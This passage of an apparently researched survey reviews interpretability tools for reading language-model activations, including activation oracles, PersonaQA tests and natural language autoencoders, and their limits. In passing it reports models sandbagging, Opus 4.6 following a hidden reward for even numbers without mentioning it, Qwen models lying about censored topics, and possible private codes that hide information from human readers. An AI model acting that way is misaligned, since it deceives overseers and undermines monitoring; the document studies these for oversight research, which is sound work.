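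Text inversion is therefore enough to produce scores like LatentQA's. The experiment doesn't show that LatentQA's verbalizer works this way, because a separate model reconstructed the text.

### Whose facts appear in the answer

Li and colleagues created PersonaQA to separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's. The original version of the test, which Karvonen and colleagues later adapted for their oracles, covers 72 invented people, with six facts about each. Only the target model learns the facts, and the verbalizer has to state them from the target model's activations for the person's name.

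In the original version, the facts about each person fit the name. For example, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. With Llama as the target, LatentQA named the right country for 72% of people. But an ordinary Llama model that received only the name was right for 36%, so LatentQA could have gotten many of its answers by guessing from the name.

The shuffled version reassigns the facts, so that Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. LatentQA's accuracy for countries fell to 3%. Li and colleagues then scored its answers about the shuffled target model against the original facts, which that model had never been taught:

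| Attribute | Matches what the target model was taught | Matches the original facts |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 3% | 94% |
| Food | 3% | 17% |
| Drink | 0% | 3% |
| Music genre | 6% | 49% |
| Sport | 8% | 36% |
| Board game | 1% | 42% |

The verbalizer mostly gave the answers that the names suggest. The activations may also have contained these associations between names and answers, because the target model had learned from ordinary text before it learned the shuffled facts. The table shows that the verbalizer mostly missed the shuffled facts, but it does not show that the verbalizer ignored the activations.

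In a third version, the names and facts are made up. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The target model could complete sentences about these people with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute, but both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on every attribute. This is a harsh test, since the verbalizer has to produce words like "Zephyrball" that it has never encountered. The activations may also not have contained the answer, since a model that reads "My name is Gravos Brixuna" probably does not retrieve his favourite sport.

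The reverse experiment avoids both problems. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on invented facts and used an ordinary Llama, which had not been trained on them, as the target. A verbalizer that reported only what the target model had learned would score zero. Averaged over the six attributes, LatentQA scored 27% and Patchscopes 37%. These correct answers did not come from the target model, though some were probably guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers and the verbalizer had learned the list. When the target model had also been trained on such facts, the averages were 24% and 35%, so its training made no visible difference.

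These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and verbalizers trained only on LatentQA's data. Karvonen and colleagues trained verbalizers more broadly, which improved accuracy on randomly assigned facts, so a verbalizer can evidently learn to extract some of this information.

### Answers that depend on the question

Li and colleagues also changed the wording of the questions. When asked for New Zealand's "official currency", LatentQA's verbalizer answered "the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", repeating the text. When asked for the country's "monetary unit", it answered "the New Zealand dollar". Rewording lowered accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points for LatentQA and 1.4 for Patchscopes, but by much more on some tasks.

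The researchers then put wrong answers into the questions. The verbalizer corrected a question that tentatively suggested the forint, but when a question stated that the currency must be the shekel, it answered that the currency was "indeed the Shekel". An auditor who asks an oracle a leading question, such as why a model is hiding its plans, similarly risks getting an answer that accepts the premise.

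Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an activation oracle's score by about 10 percent in either direction. A difference of that size between two methods may therefore depend on the question's wording.

### Activation oracles on unfamiliar tasks

In 2026, researchers tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released on several safety-related tasks, mostly with Qwen3-32B as the target model. In one set of 77 questions about the target model's reasoning, a language model judged 49% of the oracle's answers to be vague or generic. Vague answers, such as saying that the model is unsure about a calculation, are hard to disprove and of little use.

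Other answers were specific but made up. When the researchers asked the oracle which number the model was about to give for an arithmetic problem, it kept answering 10 or 12, whether the real answer was 138 or −8,369.

The researchers designed several of the tasks so that text inversion wouldn't help. In one, the target model worked on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary detail, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. The researchers picked neutral phrases that occurred in both kinds of problem, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the activations at those words. For 53 of 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same answer for both kinds, and it never identified what was missing.

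Another task asked why the model was about to change course in its reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed answers that a language model could also give from the preceding text, about 5% remained (roughly 100 of 2,300). They also edited the earlier reasoning so that the model changed course for a different reason, but kept the words at the tested position the same. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, the new answer repeated a keyword that appeared just before that position.

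The oracle also sometimes answered from its own knowledge. Qwen models know about subjects that China censors, such as the persecution of Falun Gong, but often lie about them or refuse to discuss them. An oracle made from Qwen has the same knowledge. On some of these subjects it revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because oracle training had weakened the model's tendency to censor itself. If the researchers had tested it only with activations, they could have mistaken its own knowledge for the target model's secrets.

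In one encouraging result, the researchers steered the target model towards talking like a pirate, but so weakly that its text hardly changed. The oracle detected the change, but a language model that read the text did not. Text inversion can't easily explain this difference.

Some of the failures were partly due to scoring. The first tests found little sign that the oracle could detect whether the model had changed its answer to please the user. In a later evaluation, an original oracle got only 50% of such questions right because it nearly always answered "no". But it gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, and its AUROC was 0.83. The amount of input also mattered. An oracle for Qwen3-8B scored 1.26 out of 5 at explaining why the model was about to change course when the oracle was given one activation, and 2.10 when given 50. With 50, it did better than an ordinary Qwen3-8B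 given the full text.

The later evaluation was part of an attempt to improve the oracles, with four main changes:

- A language model cuts the target model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle has to answer it from the first part's activations. These questions replace LatentQA's.
- Training to predict surrounding text uses text that the target model wrote, instead of web pages.
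- The oracle receives activations from five neighbouring layers at once.
- The activations enter the oracle at twice the original strength.

The researchers tested the new oracles on AObench, whose tasks include predicting numbers, detecting missing information and giving different answers when the same words appear in different contexts. They described the gains in capability as marginal, although the answers were much less vague. The increase in strength raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. The researchers doubted some of their evaluations, partly because language models were poor judges of vagueness.

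They also filtered out unreliable answers by asking the same question ten times and keeping only cases where at least 80% of the answers agreed. On the secret-word test, where the oracle read a single activation, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but left only 19% of cases. The filter removes answers that vary at random, but it wouldn't remove an answer like 10 or 12 that the oracle repeats for every problem.

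### Whether a model reads itself best

An oracle is usually a copy of its target model, which may give it an advantage over other models. Belinda Li and colleagues tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several *explainer* models to predict the results of experiments on a target model, so the correct answers came from the experiments instead of from someone's interpretation of an activation. There were three tasks:

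- **Describing a feature.** The explainer receives a direction from a sparse autoencoder and describes the inputs that activate it. The correct answers are existing descriptions, which an automated procedure wrote from texts that activate the feature.
- **Predicting the effect of a patch.** The target model completes "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes and to what. The explainer receives the replacement activation and predicts the result.
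- **Predicting the effect of a hint.** The target model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer predicts whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

The last two tasks test claims about the computation, because the correct answer is what happened when the researchers intervened. The feature descriptions are less reliable. On one measure of how well a description predicts when its feature is active, the trained explainer's descriptions scored slightly higher than the ones it had learned from.

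With Qwen3-8B as the target, the explainer made from Qwen3-8B predicted the whole result correctly for 64% of patches and 83% of hints. An explainer made from Llama-3.1-8B did so for 54% and 58%. Without explainer training, Qwen3-8B scored 5% and 9%, so access to its own activations isn't enough for a model to predict these results.

For feature descriptions, the target was Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also tested the explainers on complete activations, which none of them had received in training. Both scores in this table run up to 100:

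| Explainer | Agreement with existing feature descriptions | Predicting activity from descriptions of complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mapping learned from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mapping trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

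Belinda Li and colleagues conclude that models have *privileged access* to their own internals, meaning that a model trained to explain itself does so more accurately than other models trained to explain it. A model could have this advantage without giving any information that was unavailable from the text.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reply that the advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works with vectors in its own format, while another model first has to learn how to convert them. This explanation does not require the model to have any special ability to inspect itself.

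They argue this briefly and without an experiment on explainers, but the table supports it. Llama-3-8B, a different model from the target, explains it just as well, presumably because the two represent information in similar ways. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B does badly without a trained mapping that converts the target's activations into its own, which nearly triples its score on complete activations. On these complete activations, even an untrained copy of the target does better than a trained explainer made from a larger or unrelated model. Belinda Li and colleagues themselves suggest that similar activations produce better explanations. Millicent Li and colleagues found the same difficulty with LatentQA, whose average accuracy on the fact questions was 8% when Ministral interpreted Llama's activations and 64% when Llama interpreted its own.

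The explainer receives only text in the hint task, so shared vector formats can't directly explain that result. But a copy of the target can work out how it would answer with and without the hint. Singh and colleagues discuss such *self-simulation* in connection with an earlier experiment, in which models predicted their own behaviour. Self-simulation gives a copy an advantage over an outside model, even if the copy doesn't monitor how the original reached its answer.

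Copies of the target model are just as useful as explainers, whatever the reason for their advantage. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66% of its own final scores, which were lower. Someone building an explainer is therefore better off starting from the target model.

### Controls for a convincing test

The most basic control is a model that receives the text but no activations. It should match the verbalizer in question-answering training, answer length and number of attempts. Even questions whose correct answers are calculated from hidden states need this control. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. A simple classifier did at least as well using only the input embeddings, the word vectors that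 no layer has processed yet.

The verbalizer should also be tested on the same questions without activations, and with activations from an unrelated text. If its answers stay the same, they come from the question or from its own knowledge. Asking each question in several neutral wordings, and in one that suggests a wrong answer, would show how much the answers depend on the wording.

Tests of whether a model can detect changes to its activations should also check whether it reports a change when only its prompt is unusual. Singh and colleagues told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether this had happened. In some trials they injected one by steering, and in others they only added text telling the model to be obsessed with some subject. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 11% of the trials with steering, 48% of the trials with only the unusual text, and none of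 the ordinary trials. Without the text-only trials, the 11% would have looked like weak but genuine detection. The same comparison in the pirate experiment would help show whether the oracle can tell steering from a prompt that asks for pirate talk.

Millicent Li and colleagues suggest ruling out the verbalizer's own knowledge by using inputs to which the target and the verbalizer give different answers, and checking whether the activations change the verbalizer's answers. The strictest version would use two copies of a target model, one fine-tuned on the claim that an invented person comes from Portugal and the other on the claim that he comes from Peru. Both copies read the same sentence, and a verbalizer that has learned neither claim receives the activations and the same question. Text inversion would recover the same sentence from both copies, and a guess from the name would give the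 same country for both. If the answers reliably match each copy's fine-tuning across many invented people, with the countries assigned at random, the difference must come from the activations.

If the answers don't differ, the verbalizer may have missed the information, or the activations may not contain it. A probe trained on activations for other people and tested on activations for this person could help distinguish these cases. If the probe finds the country and the verbalizer doesn't, the verbalizer missed information that was present. Swapping the relevant activations between the two copies would test whether the target models use the information. If the first copy then answers "Peru" when asked where the person comes from, the verbalizer has decoded something that affects the target model's behaviour.

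## Natural language autoencoders, 2026

Pan, Karvonen and their colleagues trained verbalizers on questions whose answers researchers already had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one without any such answers. A second model, the *reconstructor*, receives only the verbalizer's text and predicts the original activation from it. The text scores higher the closer this prediction is to the actual activation.

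A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a bottleneck, in this case a text of fewer than 500 tokens. The verbalizer never receives a question, so no question can suggest an answer to it. But the score measures only how much the text helps the reconstructor, so the text doesn't have to be true, or even readable, to score well.

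### From an activation to text and back

Let $h$ be the target model's activation at one token and one fixed layer. The verbalizer $V$ samples a text $z$, and the reconstructor $R$ computes an estimate $\hat{h} = R(z)$ from the text alone. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big].$$

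Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

In an invented example, two activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor returns $(0.8, 0.3)$ and $(0.1, 0.6)$, the squared errors are 0.13 and 0.17, and their average is 0.15. FVE is then $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.70$. Because the formula uses squares, the typical error is still about 55% as long as the error from guessing the average every time, rather than 30%.

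The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector in four or five short pieces of text, and a placeholder where the activation, multiplied by a fixed number $\alpha$, replaces the word vector. In the open models, $\alpha$ makes the inserted vector much longer than an ordinary word vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers largely unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it. As a rule of thumb, they set $\alpha$ to the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the target layer. They also weakly recommend replacing $\alpha$ with a learned mapping, which worked slightly better in informal tests.

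The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It processes the text inside a fixed prompt that asks for a summary. A learned matrix and a constant vector then convert the activation at the prompt's last token into $\hat{h}$. The conversion is necessary because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, that activation is the model's state after a prompt containing a description, not the state the reconstructor has to recover.

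### Why the pair needs a warm start

Two copies of the target model can't do this job without training. The verbalizer's first layer normally receives only word vectors, so the verbalizer responds to an activation from a late layer with nonsense, and training becomes unstable. In some early runs the text became garbled even as the loss and FVE improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore prepare both models with ordinary supervised training. They cut off passages at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next words. One passage, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off after "described in detail in the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary includes the style of a formal historical chronicle, the move to the next day's cabinet meeting, and the need to finish the word "Joseon". The verbalizer learns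 to write each summary from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor learns to recover that activation from the summary. This *warm start* typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude receives the passage but never the activation, so its summary can mention details that the activation lacks and omit information that the activation holds. Claude is asked what the model "must be 'thinking about'", so the verbalizer learns to write in the form of one model's guesses about another. Trained verbalizers still write short paragraphs with bold headings, and the last paragraph usually describes the final token, as Claude's instructions required.

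Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. To limit these biases, they took about 95% of the training text from material like web pages rather than chats. To summarize a chat, Claude would have to guess what an AI assistant was thinking, and its own ideas about assistants might enter the summary. The next stage needs no summaries, so for the open models, half of the activations in that stage came from chats.

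### The training loop

After the warm start, each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a batch of activations, and have the verbalizer sample a group of explanations for each.
2. Run the reconstructor on every explanation, and change its weights slightly to reduce the squared distance between $\hat{h}$ and $h$.
3. Score every explanation by how well the reconstructor did with it, and make the better ones more probable.

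The second part is plain regression, with explanations as inputs and activations as targets. The third needs reinforcement learning because the verbalizer, like the bird captioner, samples its words. Both updates run in parallel on the same batch, and the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer.

The reward for explanation $z_i$ is the negative logarithm of its squared error, $r_i = -\log \lVert h - R(z_i) \rVert^2$. (A logarithm of the distance itself would differ only by a factor of two, which the next step removes.) For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which compares each explanation with the others for the same activation:

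$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Training then changes the verbalizer's weights in the direction $\sum_i A_i \nabla \log V(z_i \mid h)$, and GRPO limits the size of the change. An explanation that scores below its group's average becomes less probable, whereas in the bird captioner every sampled sentence became more probable, by different amounts.

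Here is one group for the passage about the Korean court, with invented explanations and errors:

| Explanation | Squared error | Reward | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean court chronicle that quotes King Sejong, breaks off after "Jos" | 0.05 | 3.00 | +1.34 |
| Korean court chronicle, breaks off after "Jos" | 0.10 | 2.30 | +0.45 |
| Account of a political purge | 0.20 | 1.61 | −0.45 |
| Recipe for soup | 0.40 | 0.92 | −1.34 |

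The best-scoring explanation falsely claims that the passage quotes King Sejong. His name might still move the reconstructor's estimate towards texts about Korean kings, and therefore towards $h$. A detail that improves the reconstruction raises the reward even if it is false.

A further term keeps the text readable. Training subtracts

$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(V \,\|\, V_{\text{init}})$$

from the reward, where $V_{\text{init}}$ is the verbalizer after the warm start and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages $\log\big(V(z \mid h)/V_{\text{init}}(z \mid h)\big)$ over the verbalizer's own samples. If training has made a garbled text 1,000 times as probable as it was, the logarithm is 6.9, and the text has to earn that much times $\beta$ in extra reward. The same term protects everything else the verbalizer picked up from Claude's summaries, including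 whatever biases they contain.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the logarithm to the reward because a few unusually long activations in Gemma-3-27B, an open model, produced enormous errors. They later solved that problem by scaling all activations to length 1, but kept the logarithm. In informal tests without it, training was slower, but the explanations were better written at the same FVE.

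### Reconstruction scores and cost

Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by roughly the same amount. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. Others have obtained similar figures. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder describes a run on an open model with 27 billion parameters in which FVE rose from 0.53 to about 0.78 in 800 steps. In *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA*, ceselder saves memory by training low-rank corrections for the verbalizer and the reconstructor instead of two full models.

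For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. That is 576 processor-hours, compared with about 10 for Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. Using the trained verbalizer also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer would require generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of longer transcripts, and say that the compute required also rules out explaining every token while a model is in training.

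### Whether better reconstruction means more information

To test whether explanations improve as FVE rises, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each of three Claude models: Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Each autoencoder takes activations from two-thirds of the way through its model. They used five evaluations. In each, researchers can anticipate something the activation should contain, and a grader tries to recover it from the explanation. The subjects include text classification, user traits implied by the context (such as gender or occupation), hints given to a model that reasons step by step, and *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately answers badly, in this case for safety reasons.

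Scores on the evaluations rose during training for all three models, although some of the gains were small. The classification score for the Opus 4.6 explanations rose from 83% to 86%, while FVE rose from the warm-start level to at least 0.6. Evidently, most of what the explanations conveyed about a text's class was already there after the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the gain may have been small because the activation lacks the rest of the information, the evaluation is noisy, or the information is hard to put into words.

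FVE is also a poor guide for comparing models. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training but did best on four of the five evaluations. The target models and training budgets differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

None of these results rules out text inversion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that a language model with the full input would probably score well on all five evaluations, and they use the evaluations only to compare autoencoders with one another. They argue that the verbalizer can't reproduce the whole input, because it writes fewer than 500 tokens and the training passages are longer. Its explanations sometimes quote sentences from the input word for word. But if the activation depends mainly on the last few sentences, a verbalizer wouldn't need the whole passage to score well.

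To test whether autoencoder training teaches a general ability to interpret activations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four points in its training and fine-tuned each version on Pan and colleagues' questions. All four answered questions better than a copy of Opus 4.6 fine-tuned on the questions without autoencoder training. But more reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute, did not reliably improve the answers, and the warm-started version sometimes beat the later ones. Pretraining on a much simpler task, reproducing the tokens just before the activation, often worked as well and took less compute, although two models with a lot of this pretraining kept reproducing text instead of answering the questions on one evaluation.

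### Checks for hidden codes

Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer might mention a zebra whenever the text is a legal contract, and the reconstructor would learn that "zebra" means a legal contract. FVE would then be high even though the explanation would be useless to a person.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and shuffling their paragraphs before the reconstructor received them. These changes would have disrupted a code that relied on exact words or their order. FVE fell only slightly, and this drop did not grow over training. FVE fell substantially when they compressed the explanations to two or three sentences, and also when they made them coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. They do not count these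 larger drops as evidence of a code, because both alterations remove information.

This is good evidence against codes in the wording. A code that used the zebra would survive, however, because a French translation still mentions a zebra. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports codes made of false statements in a 2026 experiment with synthetic data. The coherence rewrite also deserves more suspicion than it gets. When two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, and the fall in FVE means the reconstructor was using something in the removed text. It may have been using only the true claims, but the test can't show this.

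### Agreement with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder offers a second opinion on what an activation contains. It approximates the activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large fixed dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a *feature*, the weight $f_i$ is its strength (zero for nearly all features), and $b$ is a constant vector. Because a feature's strength comes from a simple calculation on the activation, a sparse autoencoder can add much less information of its own than a language model can.

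In the comparison, the explanations agreed strongly with the active features, although Fraser-Taliante and colleagues say the agreement is hard to measure precisely because the explanations are often more specific. For example, a feature for historical chronicles would support a claim that the text is a chronicle but couldn't support the name of a king. The agreement is therefore evidence that the general themes come from the activation, but it provides little evidence about the details.

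### Which claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on passages similar to web text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims, judge whether the passage supported them, and sort them by how specific they were. Haiku made some mistakes but was mostly reliable. The passages supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations.

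Even the false claims were usually related to the passage. The verbalizer's explanation of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the Korean title of the Joseon dynasty's annals. Such errors suggest that the activation represents the passage's subject and the verbalizer fills in a likely example.

The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructor became able to recover much more of the activation from the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage false claims, though they say one might have expected it to reduce them. The writing got steadily worse, which surprised them less because nothing in the training rewards good prose.

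A reader without the original text might still be able to identify false claims by checking whether they recur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often each claim in the final token's explanation also appeared in the explanations of the nine earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This may partly reflect the difference between themes and details, since a theme stays the same from one token to the next, while an invented quotation is likely to change. False claims would also recur if the verbalizer had a systematic bias.

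The other possible signal is the reconstructor. If a claim has nothing to do with the activation, deleting it should hardly affect the reconstruction. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the passage did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, so a false detail about the passage's subject helps the reconstructor somewhat. Both patterns were noisy for individual passages, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

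In practice, the researchers trust an explanation's themes more than its details and give more weight to claims that recur. The analysis behind this practice covered only claims about the input. It didn't measure how often explanations are false when they attribute a suspicion or a plan to the model.

### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Claims about a model's plans can at least be tested causally. Jack Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 3.5 chooses its rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it starts the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer on Opus 4.6 with the same prompt, at the line break after "grab it". The explanation mentioned a rabbit many times and included possible endings for the joke. It also contained the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer",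 which is not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses this error as an example of the method's hallucinations.

The test of whether the rabbit mattered went as follows:

1. Edit the explanation so that "rabbit" becomes "mouse", "habit" becomes "house" and "carrot" becomes "cheese".
2. Run the reconstructor on the original and the edited explanation, which gives two vectors, $\hat{h}_{\text{orig}}$ and $\hat{h}_{\text{edit}}$.
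3. Subtract them to get the direction of the edit, $\Delta = \hat{h}_{\text{edit}} - \hat{h}_{\text{orig}}$. Anything that both reconstructions get wrong in the same way cancels out.
4. While Opus 4.6 processes the prompt, add this direction to its real activation at the line break:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

5. Let the model write the second line.

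Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, which is unrelated to the scale of the verbalizer's input. At a strength of 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. Without steering, the line ended in "a starving rabbit", and one steered version ended in "a ferocious mouse". At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. But steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

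The new couplet also no longer rhymes, since neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it". The edit seems to have added a word to the line without producing a new rhyme plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the edit doesn't create a fully coherent alternative. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be poorly reconstructed.

A stricter version of the test replaces the activation with the reconstruction from the edited explanation, rescaled to the original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. So the choice of layer probably explains part of the weak result.

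### Editing "reward" to "penalty"

A vector that just made the word "mouse" more likely would pass the rhyme test, regardless of what the model had planned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried an edit that doesn't contain the expected answer. A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even ones. The model always gives an odd number without that line, but when the line is included, it almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward.

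The explanations of the activation at the end of the line of code described even numbers as rewarded. The experimenters changed "reward" to "penalty" in five of these explanations, averaged the resulting directions and added the average to the activation. They repeated this ten times with new explanations. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector of the same kind did, and every answer was still a number.

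This is the stronger result because the edit concerns the reward, while the effect appears in the number the model chooses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures a belief that influences the choice. More simply, a direction for "penalty" may make the model more cautious and therefore more obedient to the user. Applying the same direction to a prompt unrelated to rewards for even numbers would help distinguish these interpretations. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

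Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn an edit in English into a direction that affects the model in roughly the intended way. They provide less evidence about the verbalizer, because the reconstructor might produce an equally good "mouse" direction from two sentences that a person made up without reference to any activation. A useful control would be to edit a claim known to be false, such as the white jacket. If changing the jacket to red steered the model towards red jackets just as well, successful steering would not be evidence that the original claim was true.

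### Chalnev's cycle-consistent oracles

Chalnev independently developed almost the same method and called it cycle-consistent activation oracles. The term "cycle-consistent" comes from translation, where a sentence translated into another language and back should stay more or less the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of this work while writing their paper.

Chalnev's version is smaller. It takes activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B and trains low-rank corrections for both models. The warm start uses about 50,000 examples of two tasks used to train activation oracles, answering LatentQA questions and predicting nearby text, so no other model has to write summaries. Training then continues with 4,000 steps of GRPO, using four descriptions per activation. The reward is the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same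 direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity ended at around 0.8, with descriptions of up to 128 tokens.

In a retrieval test, Chalnev wrote a description of each of 1,000 activations, reconstructed a vector from each description, and checked which original activation was nearest. It was the right one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back works. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites it as early evidence that the training objective identifies activations without describing them. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, and false statements can supply them. In one of Chalnev's examples, the text was about Alice giving away apples, but the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. That description may well be enough to find the right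 activation among 1,000 assorted ones.

Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes on six yes-or-no tasks. GPT-5 answered from the description, and the probe used the activation at the last token directly. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Task | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
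| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The descriptions came close to the probes on the subject of a news story and on tense, but failed completely at identifying the language. The training text was in English, and a version also trained on other languages reached 78.5%. The comparison favours the probes because each one learns a single task from labelled examples, while a description has to cover everything in 128 tokens. This specialisation is also a practical reason to use a probe when a researcher already has a specific question.

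The problem is clearest in arithmetic. Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B expressions such as "4 * 7 =" and took the activation just before the answer. When the answer had two digits, none of the 50 descriptions contained it, and only 52% contained its first digit. Most mentioned a common number such as 5, 10 or 12. A linear probe on the same activations got the first digit right every time.

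## Whether good reconstruction makes an explanation true

If the reconstructor produces the same vector from two texts, both receive the same reward, even if one is true and the other false. A text has to carry enough information about the activation to score well, but a false sentence can carry such information too, as the mention of King Sejong did in the invented example about the Korean court.

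A text can also score well without describing the model. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the passage instead of an explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, while one of their full autoencoders reached about 0.8. A verbalizer that quoted the end of the passage could therefore achieve most of the full autoencoder's score.

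### Picking out a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld give this argument a philosophical form. They imagine an explanation which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words *identifies* the state, and the rest *characterizes* it by describing what it does. If the identifying part gives the reconstructor all it needs, the score would hardly change if one deleted the characterizing part or replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. They compare the verbalizer to a witness whose description lets the police pick a suspect out of a lineup, but who may still be wrong about what the suspect did.

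One objection is that characterizing words do affect the reconstruction, as the edit from "reward" to "penalty" showed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word moves the reconstruction to a different region of activation space, and that this movement counts toward the score whether or not the claim is true.

They are right about what the score measures, but the score could still be good evidence of truth, because true claims might usually bring the reconstructor closer to the activation than false ones do. This is reasonable to expect, since the reconstructor starts as a language model that already understands English. The tests in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims gave this idea some support. Šekrst and Geld attribute that result to how close a claim is to the passage's subject, not to its truth, and note that the tests included no claims about what a state does.

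Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true. Experiments are needed to measure how often a false claim allows reconstruction as good as a true one does.

### Implausible explanations that reconstruct well

Michael Zhang and Alex Turner ran one such experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders*. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the warm start. One learned from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries full of implausible claims. A language model then judged how many claims in the resulting explanations were plausible, given the passage and general knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports the results:

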